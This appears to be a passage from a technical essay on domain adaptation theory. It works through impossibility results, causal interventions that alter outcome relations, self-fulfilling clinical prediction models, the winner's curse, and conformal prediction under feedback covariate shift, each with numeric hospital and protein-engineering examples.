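D_h never exceeds the ordinary Kullback–Leibler divergence. Algorithms based on this approach did better than an earlier method on three standard benchmarks. But the approach does not always give a smaller number. In the heart failure example, D_h is 0.58, so the middle term is 1.08, compared with 0.5 in the original bound. The new bound also still includes λ. Wang and Mao note that replacing λ with a version calculated from samples has no clear advantage, because the learner has no target outcomes to calculate it from.

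### An example with six alternating readings

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that no method can do without λ, even when the covariate shift assumption holds. The argument starts from a small artificial example that is easy to restate in hospital terms.

Let X be a blood test reading between 0 and 11. The hospital's patients have readings of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 in equal numbers, and none of them needs admission. The clinic's patients have readings of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 in equal numbers, and all of them need admission. The hypothesis class contains every rule that predicts admission for readings below some cut-off t.

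The covariate shift assumption holds because one rule gives the right outcome at both the hospital and the clinic: patients with even readings need admission and patients with odd readings don't. No reading occurs at both places, so no reading can have different outcomes at the two.

Two cut-off rules disagree only about the readings between their cut-offs. Since the readings alternate, any such interval contains at most one more reading from one place than from the other. The largest gap is therefore 1/6, and the divergence is 2 × 1/6 = 1/3. (The total variation distance, by contrast, is as large as it can be, since the two populations have no reading in common.) For λ, consider how the errors change as the cut-off rises:

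| Cut-off t | Readings below t | Source error | Target error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 1/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 |
| 11 | 0 to 10 | 5/6 | 0 | 5/6 |
| 12 | all | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The sum alternates between 1 and 5/6, so λ = 5/6. (The paper gives values for the divergence and λ that are right only up to a constant.)

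A hospital that trains on its own records will find that the rules with cut-offs of 0 and 1 make no errors on those records, but their target errors are 1 and 5/6. For the rule with cut-off 0, which never predicts admission, the bound is 0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 1. This equals the true error, so no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions. With 1,000 alternating readings at each place instead of six, the divergence would be only 0.002 and λ would be 0.999.

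In this example, changing the class or the inputs moves the error from one term of the bound to another. If the class contained every possible rule, it would include one that separates odd from even, so λ would be 0 but half the divergence would be 1. If the hospital instead rounded odd readings down to the nearest even number, the two populations would look identical, so the divergence would be 0. But λ would be 1, because every prediction would be wrong at one place or the other. The bound for the rule that never predicts admission is 1 in all three cases.

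### Why no method can do better

Suppose a second clinic's patients have the same even readings, but none of them needs admission. The covariate shift assumption holds there too. A learner with labelled records from the hospital and unlabelled records from one of the clinics cannot tell which clinic it is. If the learner's rule predicts admission for a share a of the clinic's patients, its error is 1 − a at the first clinic and a at the second. The two errors add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more, even though each clinic has a cut-off rule that makes no errors on its patients.

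The same two-clinic example shows that nobody can estimate λ from unlabelled data. The value of λ is 5/6 at the first clinic and 0 at the second, where the rule that never predicts admission is always right.

The theorems turn this into a statement about all learners. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues say that a condition suffices for domain adaptation if one learner works for every pair of distributions that meets the condition. For any tolerance and confidence level, there must be sample sizes, chosen in advance and the same for all such pairs, at which the learner's target error is within the tolerance of the best in the class. They then prove two negative results for learners with no target outcomes:

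- The covariate shift assumption and a small divergence do not suffice, for any class whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs.
- The covariate shift assumption and a small λ do not suffice either, for classes that include the cut-off rules.

In both cases, for any learner and any sample sizes, there is a pair of distributions on which the learner's error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

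The alternating readings prove the result about divergence. For the result about λ, suppose the hospital's readings are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Patients below 70 need admission, those between 70 and 90 do not, and those above 90 do. All the clinic's patients have readings above 90. The best single cut-off for the hospital is to admit patients below 70, which is wrong for the 10% of its patients above 90. If the clinic's patients need admission, as the hospital's records suggest, this cut-off is wrong for all of them. Weighting the hospital's records towards readings above 90 moves the cut-off to 100, which correctly admits all the clinic's patients.

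If P(Y|X) has changed and none of the clinic's patients need admission, the results reverse, and the weighted cut-off is wrong for every patient while the ordinary one is right. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues use this pair of cases to show that weighting can greatly improve a model or make it much worse, even though the learner sees the same data in both cases. For the proof, they divide the readings above 90 into bands that alternate between the two places, so that no reading occurs at both. Both versions of the clinic then satisfy the covariate shift assumption, and λ is 0.2 in one and 0.1 in the other. Narrowing the bands can make λ arbitrarily small.

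If the divergence and λ are both small and the class has limited complexity, simply training on source data works. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues conclude that the covariate shift assumption is "in a sense irrelevant" here, because it cannot replace a small divergence or a small λ and adds nothing when both are small.

### How far the impossibility results reach

Importance weighting assumes overlap, which fails in these examples, but the theorems still hold after a small change that restores it. Suppose 1% of the hospital's patients have even readings, and all of these patients need admission. Overlap now holds at the first clinic, and the density ratio for even readings is 100. The rule that never predicts admission has a source error of 0.01 and a target error of 1. With 1,000 records, about ten will have even readings, and weighting will lead the hospital to the right cut-off.

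But the 1% was arbitrary. If one patient in a million has an even reading, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly include none, just as if there were no overlap. For any sample size fixed in advance, some pair of distributions with overlap requires a larger sample. The covariate shift assumption and overlap together guarantee that weighting eventually works as the sample grows, but they don't guarantee that it works by any particular sample size. That requires a limit on the weights, such as a limit on the average squared weight, which appears in the bound of Cortes, Mansour and Mohri.

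Even a strict limit on the weights may not be enough if the learner does not know them. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) reports a result that Ben-David proved with Ruth Urner for the case where no weight exceeds 2 and the learner knows a very simple class that contains a perfect predictor for the target. In the worst case, the number of labelled source and unlabelled target records must still grow with the square root of the number of possible inputs. A patient record with 40 yes-or-no entries has about 1.1 trillion possible values. To reach an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, the learner would need at least 940,000 records.

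Another objection is that real outcomes do not flip back and forth as a blood test reading rises by one. This is a good reason to expect better results in practice, but it adds an assumption about P(Y|X). Ben-David gives a guarantee for a method that assigns each target patient the outcome of the most similar source patient. The guarantee requires covariate shift, a limit on the weights, and outcomes that rarely differ between similar patients. The part of the error that depends on sample size shrinks very slowly when there are many inputs. With ten inputs, halving that part takes about 2,000 times as many records.

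Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, replace the worst case with an average. They assume that the source, the target and the true rule are drawn from a known distribution, and they work out the best possible learner for it. If that distribution makes the two clinics with even readings equally likely, no method has an average error below 1/2. If it instead gives a 99% probability that nobody at the clinic needs admission, predicting no admissions gives an average error of 1%. This improvement comes entirely from prior knowledge, so it depends on that knowledge being accurate.

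A few target outcomes can help much more. In the example with alternating readings, a single outcome is enough to identify the clinic. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues also analysed training on a mixture of source and target outcomes. Using values chosen to resemble their review data, they calculated that a learner with about 3,130 labelled target examples should ignore the source, even if source examples are unlimited. If the hospital keeps intervening, though, the clinic's population may have changed by the time its outcomes arrive.

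### What makes the theory one-shot

Whether these results extend to a sequence of transfers depends on which quantities must be fixed before others. The basic inequality, with the true divergence and the true λ, holds for every pair of distributions and every predictor h in the class, even if the target depends on h. It therefore applies to each transfer in a sequence, including transfers to a population produced by the model's own deployment.

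The version with samples is more restrictive. It assumes that the two distributions are fixed first, independent samples are then drawn from each, and a predictor is chosen last. With high probability over the samples, the bound holds for all predictors in the class at once, so the hospital can look at the data, try many models from the class and pick any of them. The unlabelled records must come from the same distribution on which the hospital will use the model. The theory is one-shot because it requires this target distribution to exist before the hospital chooses a model and to stay the same afterwards, unaffected by that choice.

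Suppose the hospital collects 10,000 unlabelled records from the clinic in January and uses them to choose a risk score. Doctors then withdraw drug D from patients with high scores, and by June the clinic's patients have different blood pressures and take different medicines. The January records still give a valid estimate of the divergence between the hospital and the clinic as it was in January. The hospital could collect new records in June and apply the bound again, but by then the score would have been in use for months. The June records also wouldn't cover the population that results from the next score, which hasn't been chosen yet. A later section covers further problems with adding up the bounds for successive steps.

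The assumption that λ is small does not itself limit the theory to one target, since it could be made for every target in a sequence. But λ is specific to a pair of distributions. Evidence that it was small between the hospital and the January clinic is not evidence that it is small between the hospital and the June clinic, particularly if the doctors' actions have changed P(Y|X). The assumption must therefore be made again for each target, before that target's outcomes are known, and each time the guarantee depends mostly on it.

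Averaging over possible targets, as Dong and colleagues do, does not remove the restriction either. In their model, the target is drawn before the learner sees any data, and the learner's choice does not affect it.

Some researchers who work with sequential systems use the bound without claiming that it applies. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, study how to choose a publicly available driving model for a particular vehicle and fine-tune it on local data. A driving model's actions affect what its cameras see next, so the distribution of target inputs depends on the model. They describe the bounds of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues as a "structural analogy" for the part of the performance gap that local data can close, and they require a road test before release. In one such test, the fine-tuned model drifted to the right on a straight road, and the safety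 driver had to take over on both trips, although fine-tuning had made the model more accurate on recorded drives. The original model had completed all five of its trips. These trips are too few to establish the cause, but Huang and colleagues withheld the fine-tuned model because of them.

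## What an intervention changes and what it leaves unchanged

Importance weighting gives the right answer only if P(Y|X) stays the same, and the first premise of the argument is that interventions can change it. Whether a particular intervention does so depends on what it acts on and on what the hospital records. A structural causal model helps us work this out in advance. It has one equation for each variable, which sets the variable's value from its direct causes and random noise. A causal graph is a diagram of the same structure, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the rest unchanged.

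### Conditioning and intervening

Suppose a hospital sends nurses to visit some of its patients at home. Visits make emergency admission less likely, but the nurses mostly visit the sickest patients.

| Illness | Share of patients | Share visited | Admission if visited | Admission if not visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Severe | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Let V be 1 for patients who receive visits. Of these patients, 80% are severely ill, so their admission rate is P(Y=1|V=1) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. The rate for the other patients is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.28. Someone who saw only these two rates might conclude that visits cause admissions.

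If the hospital instead visited everybody, half of the visited patients would be severely ill, and P(Y=1|do(V=1)) would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30. If it visited nobody, the rate would be 0.40, so visiting everybody prevents ten admissions per 100 patients. Conditioning on V=1 selects the patients nurses already visit, while under do(V=1) nurses also visit the patients they would otherwise have left out.

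The general rule starts from the joint distribution, which is a product with one factor for each variable. Here, with Z for severity, it is P(z) P(v|z) P(y|v, z). An intervention that sets V removes the factor for V and keeps the others:

P(z, y | do(V = v)) = P(z) P(y|v, z)

Drug regulators face this distinction when they approve a drug for its effect on a marker, such as a blood reading, before they know its effect on health. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, give the example of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the US regulator approved because it reduced plaque in the brain. Later results showed no benefit to patients. In the worst case, a drug improves the marker but harms the patient. Hsiao and colleagues estimate how much the relation between marker and outcome would have to differ from that in an earlier trial before such a result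 became likely.

### Four places to intervene

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) describes a graphical test for whether P(Y|X) changes between source and target. The test adds a node to the causal graph, with an arrow to every variable whose equation or noise differs between the two. If the recorded inputs block every path from this node to Y, then P(Y|X) is the same in both.

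A recorded variable blocks any path that runs through it, unless two of the path's arrows point into it. In that case, the path is open there if the hospital records the variable or one of its effects, and blocked otherwise. For example, suppose nurses visit patients who are severely ill or live nearby. A visited patient who lives far away is probably severely ill, even though distance and illness are unrelated in the whole population.

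The first intervention is on a cause of Y, and the hospital starts to visit everybody. If it records severity, the admission rates in the table still hold for every combination of severity and visits. Visited patients get a density ratio of 5 if their illness is mild and 1.25 if it is severe, and all others get 0. The weighted admission rate is 0.1 × 5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.30, which equals P(Y=1|do(V=1)). Covariate shift theory therefore predicts the result of this intervention from records made before it. The theory would also apply to a long series of changes to the visiting policy, because P(Y|V, Z) would stay the same.

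If the hospital does not record severity, the same intervention violates the assumption. The new policy and severity both affect V, so conditioning on V without severity opens a path between the policy and Y. All visited patients get a weight of 2, and the weighted estimate is 0.42.

An intervention on the common cause has a similar effect. Suppose a vaccination campaign cuts the share of severely ill patients from 50% to 20%. If severity is recorded, only the mix of patients changes. If it isn't, the admission rate falls from 42% to 30% among visited patients and from 28% to about 22% among the rest, even though visits work as well as before. This is the same problem as with the unrecorded stage of heart failure.

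Interventions on an effect of Y matter mainly in diagnosis, where doctors infer a disease from its symptoms. Suppose 20% of patients on a ward have an infection, and 90% of infected patients have a fever, compared with 10% of the others. Only 2.7% of patients without fever then have an infection. If the ward gives everyone a drug that suppresses fever but does not treat infection, nobody has a fever, but 20% still have an infection. Overlap holds, since the source contains many patients without fever, but weighting the source data still gives an estimate of 2.7%.

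*Domain adaptation under structural causal models* (Chen and Bühlmann, 2020) compares the two causal directions in small linear models. When the inputs cause the outcome and an intervention shifts the inputs, the mean squared error of a model trained on the source stays at 0.200. When the outcome causes the inputs, the error rises from 0.040 to 2.600. Here the model gives a weight of 0.4 to each of two inputs, and the intervention lowers both by 2. The model's predictions are therefore 1.6 too low on average, which adds 1.6² = 2.56 to the error.

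The source data may not be enough to determine which of these cases applies. Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, show that for any linear model with normally distributed variables in which X causes Y, there is an equivalent model in which Y causes X that produces the same source distribution. The two models differ only in what happens after an intervention.

Finally, an intervention may change Y's own mechanism, as the same-day clinic described earlier does by preventing some emergency admissions. The added node then points directly at Y, so no recorded input can block the path. The hospital could add an input for whether the clinic is open, which would make P(Y|X) stable again. But the source would still contain no records from when the clinic was open, so overlap would fail instead.

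The first premise therefore holds only for some interventions. It is false for interventions on recorded causes of Y if everything that affects both those causes and Y is also recorded.

### Predictions that change the treatment

One cause of Y is often missing from X because it comes later: the treatment that doctors choose after seeing the prediction. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues study this case in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. If doctors choose a treatment T using only X, then

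P(Y | X = x) = Σ π(t|x) P(Y | X = x, do(T = t))

where the sum runs over the possible treatments and π(t|x) is the probability that a patient with inputs x receives treatment t. P(Y|X) is therefore an average over the treatment policy in force when the hospital collected its data. If doctors act on a prediction in a way that changes this policy, they change P(Y|X) for every group in which the treatment makes a difference.

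Their main example is the medical centre described earlier, which uses a survival model to allocate radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. Let Y record whether a patient survives for six months, and let X record whether the tumour grows fast or slowly. Suppose that half the patients have fast-growing tumours and half have slow-growing ones, and that radiotherapy helps only the patients with fast-growing tumours.

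| Tumour | Survival with therapy | Survival without therapy | Survival before the model | Survival after the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Slow-growing | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The medical centre used to give everybody the therapy, so a model trained on its records correctly predicts survival of 0.5 for patients with fast-growing tumours and 0.8 for those with slow-growing tumours. To reduce overtreatment, the centre now gives the therapy only to patients with good predicted survival, which means those with slow-growing tumours. Survival with fast-growing tumours falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and overall survival falls from 0.65 to 0.50.

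The share of patients with each kind of tumour has not changed, so every density ratio is 1 and importance weighting still gives an overall survival of 0.65. The divergence between the two input distributions is 0, so no comparison of old and new inputs could detect the problem, however many records it used. In the bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, the whole change appears in the joint error λ.

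Adding the treatment to the inputs would make the relation stable, since P(Y|X, T) is the same before and after. But the old records include no untreated patients, so they contain no evidence of what happens without the therapy. If the centre had randomly withheld the therapy from some patients of each kind, it could have estimated the figure of 0.2 before changing its policy.

Measures of accuracy improve in this example. A rule that predicts survival for slow-growing tumours and death for fast-growing ones was wrong for 35% of patients before the change and 20% afterwards. Discrimination, how well a model separates patients who survive from those who don't, also improves. Its usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.66 to 0.80 because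 the patients with the worse prognosis now do even worse.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen quite generally. They assume that X, T and Y each take two values, that the old policy treated everybody or nobody, that the new one treats only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome exceeds a threshold, and that P(X) stays the same. If the treatment does not lower the probability of the outcome for either value of X, the AUC cannot fall after deployment. When the outcome is survival, this condition holds for any treatment that helps some patients and harms none.

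Whether the new policy harms patients depends on whether it withdraws a treatment that helped or adds one that hurt, not on the model's accuracy on past data. In simulations, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

A higher AUC can also mean that patients benefited. If the centre had treated nobody before and the therapy helped patients with slow-growing tumours, treating them would widen the survival gap by improving survival in the group that already had the better prognosis. To interpret a change in AUC, the centre needs to know at least what the old policy was and whether the outcome is desirable.

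The result on calibration is stricter. With a calibrated model, for example, half of the patients with a predicted survival of 50% survive. Suppose a model is calibrated on past data and the new policy treats the two groups differently. The model stays calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, the treatment is unchanged or has no effect. A centre that insisted on continued calibration would therefore reject every model that changed survival, including those that improved it.

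Van Amsterdam and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that a model which stays calibrated is not useful for treatment decisions. If the centre had withdrawn radiotherapy only from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 0.5 and 0.8 and the model would have stayed calibrated, but those patients would have avoided the side effects.

They prefer to test a model with a trial that gives it to randomly selected caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment can mislead if other policies change at the same time. To build models, they recommend predicting the outcome under each possible treatment, which requires trial data or records with no unmeasured common causes of treatment and outcome. Their theorems concern a single deployment without repeated retraining, which a later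 section covers.

### Using the relations that survive

Even if P(Y|X) changes for the full record, a model can use a part of the record whose relation to Y is stable. Kostin and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model of skin cancer, in which two inputs are causes of Y and two are symptoms:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, X₃ = Y + noise, X₄ = Y + noise

All the noise terms have variance 1. Between source and target, an intervention adds t to each of X₁, X₂ and X₃, on top of any change from their causes. It does not change the equations for X₄ and Y. Three models trained on the source have the following mean squared errors.

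| Inputs used | Target error | With t = 0 | With t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, X₂, X₄ | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 1.33 |

The shift in the causes does no harm, since the models that include both causes account for it. The shift in X₃ harms the model with all four inputs, which gives this symptom a weight of 1/3 and so makes an average error of t/3. Leaving out X₃, as the stable models do, is worthwhile only if t is above about 1.2. For smaller shifts, it discards useful information.

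Choosing the stable inputs is easy if the graph and the location of the shift are known. Otherwise, one can compare several sources. Invariant causal prediction finds every set of inputs whose relation to Y is the same in all sources, and keeps only the inputs that belong to every such set. Under certain conditions, those inputs are causes of Y.

The variables the method returns may not be enough for safe prediction. If two sources in the skin cancer example differ only in X₁, the method returns X₁ alone. The target error is then 2 + t², because the model ignores X₂, which also shifts in the target. A relation that was stable under past interventions can break when someone intervenes on a variable that never changed before. This is a serious limitation for an adaptive sequence, where people may choose the next intervention because nobody has tried it.

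A few target outcomes can help choose between candidate models. Kostin and colleagues prove that the number needed to pick the best candidate is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap in target error between the best candidate and the next best. This result assumes ample source data and a best candidate that is close to optimal. They also prove that no algorithm can reliably do much better. Large shifts make the choice easier because the gap grows with t². However large the gap, the method still needs a minimum number of target outcomes, which grows with the number of inputs.

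Kostin and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training on source data often beats causal methods on realistic benchmarks. In their gene expression experiment, where many relevant variables were unobserved, invariant causal prediction accepted no set of inputs, so they had to start from all 512 possible sets and use target outcomes to choose among them.

Ha and Chen study linear models in which Y causes the inputs and an intervention changes many inputs in only a few independent ways, as a new scanner might. For three kinds of intervention, they show that the number of target outcomes needed depends on the number of independent changes rather than the number of inputs. If an intervention changes 1,000 measurements in five independent ways, the error due to having only n target outcomes shrinks roughly as 5/n instead of 1,000/n.

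In one of these cases, unlabelled target inputs show which directions have changed, so the few outcomes are needed only to determine how the model should change along those directions. This does not work when X causes Y, because the target inputs then contain no information about P(Y|X).

The causal direction also affects whether making source and target inputs look alike reduces error. Chen and Bühlmann tested a method that uses only combinations of inputs whose average is the same in the source and target. When Y caused the inputs and the intervention did not shift Y, the method reduced the target error from 2.600 to 0.086. When the intervention also shifted Y, the method increased the error from 0.200 to 4.066. When the inputs caused Y, it increased the error from 0.200 to 16.333. A hospital that does not know which case it faces could therefore make its model much worse by adapting it.

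Transportability theory addresses the more general question of whether one can calculate a target quantity from source data, given a causal graph and a list of the mechanisms that may differ. A stable P(Y|X) is sufficient for this but not necessary, as *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) shows with an example. All the variables are digits from 0 to 9, and arithmetic is modulo 10. Y is X₁ − X₂ plus noise in the source and X₃ − X₂ plus noise in the target. No subset of the three inputs has the same relation to Y in both domains. But a learner that knows which inputs affect Y in each domain can learn noisy subtraction from the source and apply it to X₃ and X₂, without any target outcomes.

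If the learner lacks this knowledge, it must use target outcomes to search for a combination of mechanisms that works. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim prove that this search can succeed with few target outcomes if a small combination is enough. The largest combination the search can handle grows only with the cube root of the number of outcomes, so doubling the combination's size takes about eight times as many outcomes.

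### What a model must know to survive every intervention

A model that must handle one known intervention may need only a set of stable inputs. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) examines what an agent needs to handle a very large set of interventions. The agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Prediction is a special case, in which the decision is the predicted outcome and the utility is minus the loss. The agent knows which intervention has taken place but cannot retrain afterwards. Its regret is the best possible expected utility minus its own expected utility.

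The theorem concerns local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that ignores all other variables. Examples are setting it to a constant, adding 3 to it, or swapping yes and no. A mixture of interventions carries out one of several at random, with given probabilities. By the theorem, for almost all decision tasks that meet its assumptions, the optimal policies under all such mixtures determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that influence utility. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, its policies determine an approximate causal model, whose error grows in proportion to the regret. The converse also holds, so an accurate enough causal model is sufficient for low regret.

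The proof identifies the mixtures of interventions at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent predicts Y without seeing any inputs, scoring 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Let q = P(Y=1|do(X=1)) be unknown but above one half. A mixed intervention sets Y to 0 with probability p and sets X to 1 otherwise. The probability that Y = 1 is then (1 − p)q, so as p increases, an optimal agent predicts 1 until this probability falls to one half. If it switches at p = 0.375, then q = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

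Repeating the test with X set to 0 gives P(Y=1|do(X=0)), and any difference between the two probabilities shows that X affects Y. An agent with regret of up to 0.05 might switch anywhere between p = 0.34 and p = 0.41, which puts q between 0.76 and 0.84. Errors of this size can hide weak causal effects.

*Summary of robust agents learn causal world model* on the Alignment Forum explains informally that an agent that controls an outcome despite disturbances must take into account the outcome's causes, the causes of those causes, and so on.

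Besides low regret under every mixture of local interventions, the theorem assumes that the best policy depends on the environment's distribution, since otherwise a fixed policy could succeed without causal knowledge. The set of variables must include all common causes, though the agent need not observe them. "Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects only the spread of the utility and never its average. The theorem shows only that someone with access to the agent's policies could reconstruct the model, not how the agent stores its causal knowledge.

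Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions without experimenting, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. The theorem does not imply that training will provide this knowledge. If the training data fit two causal models that require different decisions after an intervention, no algorithm can guarantee low regret under both. Source data alone usually leave this ambiguity, so a guarantee for all local interventions needs either data from interventions or further causal assumptions.

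Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer interventions to need less causal knowledge, but they do not work out how much. Their proofs also exclude decisions that affect utility by changing the environment, so they can apply to predicting what will happen to a patient but not to treating one. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a similar result without this restriction.

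*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only low average regret over a set of test tasks, rather than low regret in every case, and allows agents that choose partly at random. In each task, the agent bets on whether an action will lead to a particular state more than k times in n attempts. In fully observed environments, an agent that bets well must implicitly know roughly how likely each action is to move it from one state to another. These probabilities describe the effects of interventions if choosing an action amounts to setting it from outside. They do not generally determine counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who died under one treatment would have survived under another.

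In Nayebi's bound, the error in the recovered probabilities shrinks as n grows, so long, demanding tasks reveal more about what an agent must know. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that agents that consider only the next step can behave optimally without knowing these probabilities.

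## Test inputs chosen with the help of the trained model

The argument's second premise is that the theory needs a target fixed independently of the training data, and that choosing the target adaptively removes this independence. To test this premise separately, we need a case in which P(Y|X) stays the same while somebody uses a model to choose the target, as in the earlier example of the protein engineer.

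### Feedback covariate shift

Fannjiang and colleagues call this situation feedback covariate shift and define it in three steps:

1. The engineer draws training records independently, each with an input from P(X) and an outcome from P(Y|X).
2. These records determine a new distribution of inputs. For example, the engineer fits a model to them and favours proteins with high predictions.
3. The test input comes from this new distribution, and its outcome comes from the same P(Y|X) as before.

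The rule in step 2 can be any function of the training records that ignores their order. In ordinary covariate shift, the target is the same whichever records the engineer draws, and the test record is independent of them. Under feedback covariate shift, the target depends on which records the engineer drew.

Using the trained model to choose test inputs makes it harder to prepare for the target distribution. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023) describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem in *Is novelty predictable?* An engineer could train the model to be accurate on her designs if she knew where they would lie, but she finds that out only after training it.

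### Why the winner is overrated

Suppose an engineer considers 100 designs, all with a true value of 0. She measures each once, with an independent error that follows a standard normal distribution, and her model predicts that each design's value equals its measurement. The average prediction error is 0 for a design picked at random, but about 2.5 for the design with the highest prediction, because that design has the largest of the 100 measurement errors.

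The average overestimate grows with the number of designs searched, from 1.5 standard deviations with 10 designs to 3.2 with 1,000. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the same formula for bidders who each estimate the value of one item, where the effect is called the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) traces the version for decisions, the optimizer's curse, to work by Smith and Winkler in 2006.

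Picking the design with the highest prediction can still be a good idea. If the designs' true values vary as much as the errors do, the winner's prediction averages 3.5 and its true value averages 1.8. That is much better than a random design, though worse than the best of the 100, whose true value averages 2.5. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, gives three definitions of the winner's curse. One compares the winner's estimate with its own true value, another compares it with the true value of the best option, and a third uses a comparison with a control.

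Overrating can also occur without competition between designs. Suppose an engineer tries one mutation at a time and keeps it if the measured effect is positive. Every mutation lowers the protein's value by 1, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1. She will keep about 16% of the mutations, and their measured effects will be too high by 1.53 on average, so they will appear to raise the protein's value by about 0.5.

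Importance weighting does not correct this kind of bias, even with exact weights. In the example with 100 equally good designs, the source is uniform over them and the target is the winner alone. The density ratio is 100 for the winner and 0 for the others, so the weighted average of the measurements is the winner's measurement, about 2.5, while the true average in the target is 0. The covariate shift assumption and overlap both hold, but the weighting identity also assumes that the weights are a fixed function of the input, and here they depend on the measurement errors they multiply. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) makes the similar point that when a learner updates a policy repeatedly, importance ratios account for the difference between the old and new policies but not for the new policy's dependence on earlier data.

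If the engineer measured every design again and applied the weights to the new measurements, the estimate would be right on average. But fresh data remove only errors due to chance. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the past treatments were randomly assigned, the model is accurate and calibrated on past data, and the analyst splits the sample. The model's estimate for the treatment it recommends is still close to the best achievable outcome, while the actual outcome is zero. This happens because the model is misspecified and optimisation leads to treatments where data are sparse and the model is wrong. Splitting the sample does not prevent this, because models fitted to the two halves can share the same error.

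### Targets that concentrate on a model's errors

If a model is wrong on exactly 1% of source inputs and the target consists of only those inputs, the source error is 0.01 and the target error is 1.

The density ratio is 100 for the inputs in the target and 0 for the rest. In general, if no density ratio exceeds W, the weighting identity implies that

ε_T(h) ≤ W ε_S(h)

With W = 100, the guarantee rises from 0.01 to 1. No better guarantee is possible from these two numbers alone, because the example reaches the limit. More source training data would not help if the model's class contained no better model.

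If the target were instead a random 1% of inputs, the largest density ratio would still be 100, but the expected target error would be 0.01. The harm therefore depends on whether the target concentrates on inputs where the model is wrong, as well as on its distance from the source. An engineer who searches for the highest predictions will tend to find proteins whose predictions are too high, even if she isn't looking for errors.

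Independent test records from the source can reveal the problem if enough of them belong to the target. With only 50 records, there is a 61% chance that none do, in which case the weighted estimate is 0.

### Confidence sets that account for the choice

An engineer can report a set of values that contains the true one with a stated probability, such as 90%, instead of a single prediction. Conformal prediction is a general method for constructing such sets. In the simplest version, she trains a model on some records and calculates the size of its errors on others that she held back. If a new protein comes from the same distribution as the held-back records, the model's error on it is equally likely to take any rank among the errors on those records. A range that extends roughly the 90th percentile of these errors on either side of the prediction will therefore contain the true value about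 90% of the time.

In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) extended the method to ordinary covariate shift by weighting each error by its density ratio. They tested it on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. With a target of 90%, after a simulated shift in the inputs, unweighted sets contained the true value 82.2% of the time and weighted sets 90.8% of the time. Their guarantee assumes one fixed density ratio and a test record independent of the training data.

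Fannjiang and colleagues removed the assumption of independence. For each candidate value y of the new protein, their method adds the protein to the training records as though y were its true value. It then works out how likely each of the n + 1 records was to be the test record. If record i had been the test record, the engineer would have trained her model on the other n, including the new protein with value y, and this would have led to a different target distribution. The weight on record i is therefore proportional to

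(density of X_i under the target that the other n records would have produced) / (density of X_i under the source)

The weights thus depend on the whole data set and on the candidate value. Suppose there are only two proteins, A and B, equally common in the source. The engineer has measured each once, A at 1.0 and B at 0.4. Her rule is to test the protein with the higher measured average, so she tests A again. Under ordinary covariate shift, the earlier record of A would have a density ratio of 2 whatever the new measurement is.

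With a candidate value of 0.8, A would still have beaten B if its two measurements had come in the opposite order, so the density ratio is still 2. With a candidate value of 0.2, A would have lost to B in the opposite order and the engineer would not have tested it again, so the ratio is 0. The earlier record of A then provides no evidence against the low value, since she tested A again only because its first measurement was high.

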